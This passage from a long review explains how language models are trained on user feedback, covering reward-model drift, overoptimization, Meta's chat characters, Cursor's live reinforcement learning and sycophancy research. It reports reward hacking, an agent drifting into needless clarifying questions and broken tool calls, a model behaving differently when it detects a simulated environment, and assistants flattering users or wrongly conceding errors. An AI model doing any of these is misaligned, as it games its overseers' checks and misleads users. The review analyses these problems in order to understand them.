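Better text may not account for all of the increase in click-through rate. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, and Meta's system tends to show the variations that perform best. Having more variations to choose from could have raised the rate even if the average text was no better. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to use and could edit them first.

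The study shows that a company can use old results to train a model that writes new text, even with a reward model only slightly better than chance on individual pairs. This is encouraging for training assistants, whose feedback is also noisy. But Jiang and colleagues had much better data than most assistants produce. Thousands of people saw each text, everything else about the ad stayed the same, and every view was recorded as a click or no click. Usually only one person sees an assistant's reply, and it is hard to tell what it means when that person gives no feedback.

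Advertisers want clicks, but they want sales more. Jiang and colleagues used clicks only because sales were too rare to measure well. A tenant who asks an assistant to summarize a lease wants to understand it, but the company that runs the assistant may never learn whether the summary left out something important. Assistants are most like advertising when someone can check their results later. Jiang and colleagues suggest using resolution rates for customer support and test scores for teaching, but they tested neither. Their experiment also didn't include a model trained on annotators' preferences, so it can't show whether measured results make a better reward than human judgement.

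## How reward models and prompts go out of date when the model changes

A user-signal model learns from users' prompts to an earlier version of a language model, its replies, and reactions that reflected what users expected at the time. The prompts, replies and expectations may all have changed by the time a company uses the user-signal model to train the next version. Reward models trained on paid annotators' judgements have the same problem, and most of the published evidence is about them.

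### What changes between versions

Training is meant to change a model's replies, so the new replies may differ from the ones the reward model was trained on. For example, if the new model mostly writes short lease summaries, a reward model trained on ratings of long ones may have learned to penalize repetition and reward headings. Its training data will include few examples of what a three-sentence summary can safely leave out.

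Users' prompts change as well. A tenant who got a good summary may come back with the landlord's letter and ask whether the rent increase is allowed. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early family of chat models, reports signs of this among hired annotators, who wrote prompts in weekly batches and compared two replies to each. Replies to later prompts got lower reward scores, which the team took to mean that the prompts had become harder. This is only suggestive, since reward scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable. In a long chat, the prompt also includes the assistant's earlier replies, so stored prompts contain the earlier model's writing even if users still want the same things.

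People's idea of a good reply can change too. A summary that impressed a user in 2023 might get a thumbs-down in 2026. As the Llama 2 models improved, annotators more often said that the reply they chose was only negligibly better or that they were unsure, though this doesn't prove that they had become stricter. More of their choices depended on small differences, which reward models are bad at detecting. Meta's helpfulness model matched the annotators' choices on 80.7% of the pairs in which one reply was significantly better, but on only 54.7% of the near-ties.

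These changes need different remedies. A company can replace outdated prompts with recent ones, and it can ask people to judge the new model's replies. If users' standards have risen, it also needs new judgements of replies that people have already rated. Choices between two replies should remain more reliable than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in this case, because a user who has become stricter about everything would still prefer the same reply, while an old thumbs-up would now overstate how good the reply is.

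### How quality can fall while the score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training moves a model away from the replies its reward model learned from. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and treated its scores as the true quality of a reply. They trained smaller reward models to predict the judge's choices on 100,000 pairs of replies, then optimised a language model against these smaller models. The judge's scores rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. Researchers call this form of reward hacking overoptimization.

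The turning point depended on how far the language model had moved. The KL distance is the average of ln(*p* / *q*) over the new model's replies, with the starting model as the reference. If *d* is the square root of that distance, the change in true quality closely followed

choosing the best of *n* replies: *d* × (*u* − *v* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: *d* × (*u* − *v* × ln *d*)

Here *u* reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and *v* how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Larger reward models had a smaller *v*. Quality peaks at *d* = *u* / (2*v*) in the first formula, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. In the second formula, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. A company that sees only the reward model's score can't tell whether its model has passed the peak.

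Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to distribution shift. Suppose that among the starting model's replies, longer ones are always better. The reward model learns to give longer replies higher scores, and training keeps making replies longer well after extra length stops helping. Simple random errors in the scores would not explain the fall, because under the paper's assumptions true quality would still rise, though more slowly than the score.

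In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. It did not improve replies at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings. Training without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct methods such as DPO, with quality judged by GPT-4.

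### Why more old feedback isn't enough

A bigger log might seem the obvious answer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much it can help. In their simplified model, the quality of replies follows a bell curve. A log of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* replies, and the best of *N* replies beats the average by about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations. A model that moves a KL distance of *K* can gain at most √(2*K*). So if every comparison is relevant to every prompt, the gain can't exceed about

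√(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln 2*M*)

Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the limit by 38%, from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. The model has to move almost twice as far in KL distance to reach the higher limit.

The researchers tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The best true score for each amount of data followed the predicted curve closely. They only selected or reweighted replies the language model had already written, and did not retrain it. All the comparisons were between that model's own replies. Comparisons of an older model's replies would probably have helped less.

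Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited old data can leave the reward model wrong. They assume that the reward model can't reproduce human judgement exactly, which is called misspecification. More old data then brings the reward model closer to its best possible approximation for the old replies, but that approximation is usually not the best one for the new model's replies.

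Suppose lease summaries get better up to 150 words and worse after that, but the reward model can only learn a straight-line relationship between length and quality. If the old model, whose summaries users rated, wrote 50 to 150 words, the best-fitting line slopes upward, and more ratings would only make the estimate of that slope more precise. If the new model writes 150 to 300 words, the best-fitting line for its summaries slopes downward. A more flexible reward model could learn the whole curve, but only from ratings of summaries both shorter and longer than 150 words.

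Real reward models are much more flexible than a straight line, so the argument doesn't establish how large the error is in practice.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues propose retraining the reward model on the same old pairs, with more weight on those that the new model would be more likely to write. The weight of a pair is the product of the two replies' importance weights,

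(*p*₁ / *b*₁) × (*p*₂ / *b*₂)

where *p* is the new model's probability of a reply and *b* the logging model's.

Training begins as usual with a reward model trained on unweighted pairs. After the language model has generated 100,000 replies in reinforcement learning, the software calculates the weights, trains a new reward model and continues reinforcement learning with it. The software also makes the current language model the reference for the KL penalty, because the new reward model should be most accurate near that model. The process can then repeat without new labels.

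The reweighting method assumes that prompts and users' standards are the same for the old and new models, so both cancel out of the formula. Reweighting therefore can't correct for users who bring harder tasks or expect better answers.

The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to label the training pairs and evaluate the results. The table shows how often the reward model rated each model's replies higher than reference replies. The last column shows the results after two rounds of reweighting.

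| Task and model | Before preference training | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
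| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The full method did best in every row, but the gains in chat were small, and every row except the first is based on single runs. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a timed run with Pythia 1B, training took 19% longer.

The weights themselves may have contributed little. The researchers capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power of 0.001 to avoid extreme values. As a result, a pair could count at most about 0.2% more than one that both models were equally likely to write. A pair that the new model was a million times less likely to write than the old model was still counted 99% as much.

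In one comparison on Pythia 1B, updating the KL reference without changing the reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from letting the model move away from its starting point in stages. Ordinary training with a weaker KL penalty did not match the full method. The comparison did not include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so it is unclear whether the weights made a difference.

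The method also requires the probability the logging model assigned to each reply. The experiments followed one model through a single training run, so its old and new replies probably differed less than those of a released assistant and a successor built on a different pre-trained model would.

### Collecting new comparisons

The more common solution is to collect new feedback from people. Before each new round of training on Llama 2, Meta had annotators compare replies from the latest versions, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on replies unlike those it was trained on. The company collected more than 1.4 million comparisons this way and trained five successive versions. It kept the older comparisons, along with public datasets of other models' replies, and saw no sign that the public data did harm.

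Old replies were also useful for training the chat model. Its third version learned only from the second version's best replies and became worse at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, the team added the best replies from all earlier versions. *Llama 2* reports that this solved the problem but gives no figures.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts a large benefit from training in rounds. If a company covers the same total distance *d* in *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain in true quality increases by *v* × *d* × ln *k*. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds should give 2.4 times the gain of one. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the rounds' distances add up.

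*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes four rounds of RLHF with a small language model and a larger reward model as the judge. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Overoptimization decreased but did not disappear, and most methods gained little after the third round. Starting each round from the original model was most reliable. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, so improving the reward model does not necessarily correct what a model learned from an earlier one.

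### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

Nie and colleagues describe how Meta repeated this process in a product with millions of users. The company built seven versions of the model behind its AI characters before the public launch in July 2024, then released eight more, three to six weeks apart, by the following spring.

Each cycle starts with conversations from users and internal testers. Software filters out private and unsafe material, removes near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample, so that popular characters don't dominate. Annotators read the character's description and the conversation so far, then choose the more engaging of two replies. Sometimes they chat with the character themselves, and they may rewrite a bad reply.

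The team trains reward models on these choices and uses them to build the next chat model from Llama 3.1 70B. It first trains the chat model to imitate high-scoring replies to recent prompts, then uses a small amount of DPO to fix urgent problems with safety and style. Reinforcement learning then produces most of the improvement in how engaging the replies are. After offline checks, the team runs an A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. The test measures breadth, the average share of the test period in which a user was active, and depth, the amount of activity per user who was active at all.

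The reward models went out of date quickly. The next table shows how often they agreed with annotators who were judging stored conversations.

| Latest batch used in training | September 2024 pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
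| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

For conversations that annotators had held themselves, the September reward model scored 60.8% on its own batch and 50% to 51% on later ones, about as good as guessing.

Accuracy fell within a month and then stayed roughly level. Gradual changes in the chat model alone would more likely have caused a steadier decline, so some of the drop may come from other differences between batches, such as the characters they covered or where the replies came from. Disagreement between annotators also limits how accurate any reward model can be. In a separate test on pairs that three annotators had reviewed, reward models of the same type matched one randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, and 71% of the time on pairs where all three agreed.

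Changes in annotators' standards probably mattered little here. The December reward model did well on all four batches at once, which would be difficult if annotators had started to prefer what they used to reject. Meta deliberately kept the annotators' instructions almost constant, which a company can't do with its users' expectations.

Accuracy this low can still be enough to improve a model, as it was for Meta's advertising tool.

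### Old prompts with fresh replies

A company that keeps only the prompts from its logs avoids training on outdated replies, but the prompts can still be out of date. Nie and colleagues tested this by using reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

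During this training, each prompt was a fixed piece of a past conversation, and the model learned to write only the next reply. The older prompts therefore contained lines written by older characters. Chat models tend to copy the style of earlier turns, including emoji, and the test can't separate that effect from changes in what users wanted to talk about.

### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

The next table gives the A/B results for the eight public versions. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's.

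| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
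| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user conversations and the lowest on internal ones. The team took this as a sign that training had exploited patterns specific to the user conversations used to train the reward model. The fall in depth was barely statistically significant, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Version 12's failure led Meta to set its 65% ceiling and helped persuade it to use predicted reactions only for ranking replies.

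The ceiling is a crude test. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65% on user conversations, and both were among the most successful. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the new limits, but their own figures put version 14 at 68.1%. (A second reward model, which reads both replies together, put it at 64.0%.)

The gap between the two win rates separates version 12 from the others more clearly, at 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. The team now also treats a large gap as a warning, which seems sensible, although one failure in eight releases is very little evidence for either rule.

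Some of the rise in engagement came from pictures rather than better use of feedback. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and that feature alone raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the whole update did. In version 10, characters began to send pictures unprompted, and the team considered this the main reason for that version's gain.

Engagement was also the project's stated goal. The team tracked safety, needless refusals and whether characters followed their creators' instructions. Violations of those instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But annotators chose the more engaging reply, and the A/B tests measured how often and how much people used the characters. Nie and colleagues did not measure whether users benefited. A user who stays up until three in the morning talking to a character adds to its depth score, even if they regret it the next day.

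## Redeploying within hours to keep the feedback current

Meta updated its chat characters every three to six weeks, and its reward models lost much of their accuracy within a month. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, releases a slightly changed model every few hours and trains on users' reactions straight away. The data are then almost on-policy, meaning they come from nearly the same model that is being trained, so little correction for outdated feedback is needed.

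### Why the samples must be fresh

Cursor's method rests on a result called the policy gradient theorem. Suppose a model can respond to a situation in several ways, each response earns a reward, and *J* is the average reward. Then

∇*J* = the average of *r* × ∇ ln *p*

where *r* is the reward for a response and *p* is the model's probability of giving it. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each of the model's parameters increases. In plain words, engineers take each response the model gave, work out which parameter changes would make it more likely, and multiply those changes by the reward. The average shows how to adjust the model so that it earns more. The engineers don't need a formula for how users decide, only a record of what they did.

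The average has to cover the current model's responses in the proportions it produces them. Since ∇ ln *p* equals ∇*p* / *p*, a common response gets a smaller push each time it appears, which offsets its appearing more often. Suppose users always accept either of two ways to finish a line of code, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The pushes towards the two cancel out, so training leaves the model unchanged, as it should. But if the data came from an earlier version that gave the first one a probability of 0.8, the push towards it would be four times as strong as the push towards the second. Training would make the first more common even though users like both equally.

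Importance weights can correct for differences in how often the old and updated models would give each reply, but the weights vary wildly on long replies. The alternative is to give users the updated model and collect new responses after every update. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar finding for a different method, in which a model learns from lessons that software extracts from its past use. It was critical that the model that supplied the lessons matched the one being trained.

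### Tab, the code-completion model

Cursor first did this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. The editor shows the prediction if the model is confident enough, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 25 million every 90 minutes.

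Wrong suggestions are distracting, so a good completion model should sometimes show nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, handled this with a separate small model that used 11 features to score each situation, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used the reward to train Tab itself to decide when to show nothing.

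In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *a*, a suggestion earns on average

0.75 × *a* − 0.25 × (1 − *a*) = *a* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. The model earns the most reward by making suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor could raise this threshold to 40% by changing the two rewards to 0.6 and −0.4. The actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

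Under this scheme, Tab learns only from the suggestions it shows, because a reward of 0 adds nothing to the average. If training has nearly eliminated a useful kind of suggestion, the model has to produce one by chance before users' reactions can bring it back.

Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. Cursor published no comparison with a model trained on older logs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on fresh data.

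An attempt to reproduce the method shows how hard it is to study without a popular product. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a modified code editor that reports a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. But the team lacked enough users, so another language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead of users. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, just above that of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. This suggests that the training procedure works, but the scoring model supplied both the rewards and the final scores.

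### Composer, the coding agent

Composer is Cursor's agent, which reads files, edits code and runs commands. Most of its training uses simulated coding sessions, but in March 2026 Cursor described an additional stage that uses real ones. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a company can imitate a programmer's computer quite faithfully but can't imitate the programmer as well.

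Another weakness of simulation is that the model sometimes detects that it is in a fake environment and behaves differently there, according to Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

Each live cycle starts with the version of the model that people are using. The editor records what they do with the model's output, and software converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Cursor uses the rewards to adjust the model's parameters, then runs automated tests on the new version, including CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from Cursor engineers' coding sessions. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours.

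Cursor reported these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The improvements in the first two rows are small. If 10% of replies had led to a dissatisfied follow-up and the change is relative, the new figure would be 9.7%. Cursor gave no starting rates or margins of error. The shorter wait may have put users in a better mood, so the fall in complaints doesn't necessarily mean the code improved. More edits might also survive because an agent attempts fewer risky ones, and Cursor ran into a problem of that kind.

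### Broken tool calls and needless questions

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, a short instruction in a fixed format. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call, so these calls never received a negative reward. Valid attempts tended to receive one on tasks where the model usually failed. Training therefore made valid attempts less likely and invalid calls more likely, and Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as negative.

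The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so a reply that asked a question instead of editing could not lose points for bad code. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but Composer kept being rewarded for them even after it was asking too many. The share of replies with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised, but it has not published the new formula.

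Cursor deliberately built the same incentive into Tab. Tab gets a reward of 0 for showing nothing, so it makes no suggestion when one would probably fail. This works well in a completion tool, which the programmer can ignore, but someone who asks an agent to fix a bug wants it fixed. The direction of the error also depends on the reward, since Meta's user-signal models undervalued clarifying questions.

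### How far users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, including any flaw in how Cursor collects data or calculates rewards. But they argue that it also makes reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users want working code and will object, which can alert Cursor to the flaw.

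This is plausible for failures that users notice and that the reward records. If an agent's code doesn't run, the programmer will probably undo the edit or complain within minutes, and the next update will make such edits less likely.

Cursor's two cases fit the argument less well. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance could not affect training. Cursor discovered the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate. Monitoring can also reveal problems in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a simulated exercise in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model found a leftover cache file and recovered part of the deleted code from it, and Cursor's monitoring tools caught this with no users involved.

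The argument is weakest when users approve of the model's mistakes. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to stop a program from crashing, and the agent adds an instruction to ignore all errors. The crashes stop, the programmer keeps the edit, and the reward goes up. The program may be losing data, but nobody finds out for months. Feedback from more users would only reinforce the mistake. Similarly, Meta's users gave more hearts to an assistant that had begun to say goodbye far too often.

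Reward hacking arises because the reward doesn't fully capture what users want. If it did, as Jackson and colleagues correctly write, increasing the reward would have to improve the model. Live feedback removes the errors of a simulated user, but it can't correct for what real users overlook.

### What the speed costs

A five-hour cycle leaves little time for people to examine a new version. Cursor could release 33 versions in the seven days that one of Meta's A/B tests ran. It can still test some versions for longer, but it will have replaced most of them before a week's results are in. Automated tests can also miss slow declines. If each version were 0.2% worse than the last and the tests could detect only a 1% drop from one version to the next, the 33rd version would be more than 6% worse than the starting point. Comparing every version with the same older one would reveal the decline.

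Problems discovered late can be hard to undo. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), which trained a small model to write short stories, found overoptimization difficult to reverse. The researchers therefore collected a few expert judgements during training to check whether quality had started to fall. Once a company notices a problem, it can restore a saved earlier version, but it loses the improvements made since then.

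Live feedback is also noisy. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which helped Cursor with the training infrastructure, explains in the podcast that in a simulation the model can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, engineers can compare them with the four that failed. A real user makes a request once and gets one reply, so a bad reaction could mean that the reply was poor or that the task was hard. Cursor needs very large batches to average this out. The batches may also differ from one another, since a five-hour window can cover the working day in Europe but little of it in California.

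Cassano says that processors stand idle for long periods waiting for users because the live training is fully on-policy. In simulated training, Cursor avoids this by having the model produce new attempts while training continues on earlier ones. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sending updated parameters to the machines in the middle of an attempt to keep the data from falling far behind. The lag there is small because a training step takes only 5 to 15 minutes. Jackson and colleagues warn that off-policy data would make live training even harder and raise the risk of overoptimization.

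Live training can also disrupt users' work if a new version is bad, whereas a bad experiment in a simulation wastes only computing time. The model has to be good before live training starts, since people won't use a poor one and so won't provide any feedback. Cursor therefore teaches the model reasoning and tool use in simulation before the live stage, which Dzhulgakov calls the "cherry on top".

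Longer tasks could undo much of the advantage of redeploying quickly. Users usually reacted within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor releases a new version every five, at least one will come out before the user sees the result, and the feedback will be off-policy again. A short cycle could also fill the training data with quick tasks, because the long ones would not finish in time. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on long tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a complete result. Cassano says Cursor was still shortening the cycle to make training more stable, but would eventually have to lengthen it again.

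### Later releases and other companies

It is unclear whether Cursor still trains its models this way. Cursor says it built Composer 2.5 using harder simulated tasks, 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and written hints inserted where the model went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, about a model released jointly with SpaceXAI in August 2026, describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a wide range of agent tasks. Neither announcement mentions live training. SpaceXAI used Cursor records for Grok 4.6 but has not said whether users' reactions in those records served as rewards. Cursor reports that the next model, Grok 4.7, had a longer training run on harder tasks that take several hours. Live feedback on such tasks arrives late.

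Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had finished acquiring the company. Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 30, in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, that the product had become Grok Build.

Other companies train on programmers' behaviour, but there is little public evidence that they release new versions within hours. Dong (2024) describes in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* how Augment Code improved its completions by learning from what programmers did in their editors. Greylock's *RL in Real Life*, an investor's overview, names Cognition alongside Cursor as an early user of live training on accepted suggestions, but gives no details of Cognition's cycle. GitHub is more cautious with Copilot, releasing a new completion model only when statistically significant improvements hold up in developers' real work, according to *The road to better completions*.

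Tencent developed a way to learn from programmers' behaviour that relies less on quick redeployment. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a completion model on the code that programmers finally kept, whether they had accepted a suggestion, changed it or written their own. The software waits until the programmer moves on, takes the finished code from the place where the suggestion would have gone, and has another language model shorten it enough to check in seconds. The completion model then learns to imitate the result. The acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

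A programmer's own code is a useful example whichever model made the original suggestion, so old records of it lose less value than old ratings do. Training on them can still pass on an earlier model's habits, since some of the finished code will be suggestions that the programmer accepted unchanged. The method also needs users who finish the work themselves, so it suits a code editor better than a chat assistant, whose users seldom write a better version of an answer they dislike, such as a lease summary.

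Outside coding, the published work on live updates is mostly experimental. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open system that trains a personal agent while its owner is using it. A second model reads the owner's next message, scores the previous reply and extracts any correction, while the agent carries on answering. In tests with simulated users, the agent adapted to a user's preferences in about ten sessions.

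## Why training on approval makes models agree more

People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, even when a lab keeps its feedback current by releasing a new version every few hours. Suppose a tenant asks, "I can move out with a week's notice, can't I?", when the lease requires two months. A reply that says yes is pleasant to read, and the tenant may click thumbs-up before finding out that it's wrong. If enough users reward such replies, training will make them more common.

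How much training on approval increases agreement may depend on who rates the replies. Paid annotators usually rate replies to someone else's question, while users rate replies about their own beliefs, work and behaviour.

### What annotators prefer

Much of the early evidence concerns annotators. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

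Researchers tested whether human judgements encourage agreement with users by taking 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful and which one better matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the crowdworkers' choices. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

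The team also wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. A sycophantic reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison was uneven, because the sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction came without an explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but not on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers who compared the two also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder topics.

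These crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no pride at stake, and they couldn't look anything up. Their mistakes show that a persuasive falsehood can fool a rater, which is a different problem from raters liking to be agreed with.

Training on such judgements had mixed effects on sycophancy. Two forms of it increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, two of the three forms they measured decreased. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training must have contributed.

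### What users prefer

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people who had something at stake. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans did. In a test on 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

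The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with an AI model set up to either endorse or disapprove of their actions. The table shows how average answers on seven-point scales differed between people who talked to the endorsing model and those who talked to the disapproving one.

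| Measure in the live chat | Difference with the sycophantic model |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.61 |

Participants also had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and honesty, and often described it as "objective" or "fair". A rater who mistakes flattery for a neutral opinion has no reason to mark it down. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, whether replies were warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like had no significant effect on the quality ratings, so people seem to have liked the endorsement itself.

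The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants in trials tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a dislike of being criticised. The participants were also answering survey questions, so the results don't show how often they would have clicked a thumbs-up button.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta studied choices people had already made, including votes by real users. They argue that earlier studies often counted all agreement as sycophancy, even when the user was right. They had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and rate each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. They then compared three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose replies as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena is a public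 site where people type their own prompts and vote between two models' replies. Community Alignment collected choices from annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

| | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (users) | Community Alignment (annotators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
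| Preferred reply was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between "more" and "less" | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When the two replies differed in agreeableness, both the crowdworkers and the Chatbot Arena users chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is weak and often appears when agreement is appropriate, which is evidence against the idea that human feedback simply teaches models to flatter.

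That is a fair reading of the annotators' choices, but the users' votes are more worrying. The largest gap in the table is for users whose moral or interpersonal claims were invalid, the kind of case Cheng and colleagues studied. The gap among Chatbot Arena users also rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was, but it fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers. The datasets contain different prompts and replies, so this doesn't prove that users are worse judges than annotators. Some of the narrower categories may also contain few comparisons, since the researchers reported any category with more than 100.

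Evidence from an assistant's own feedback buttons is scarcer, but a 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues found that risky Claude conversations received thumbs-up ratings at above-average rates. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by validating what they already thought, and less often by inventing false information. The thumbs-up ratings covered whole conversations, however, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more critical reply.

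### How training amplifies a preference

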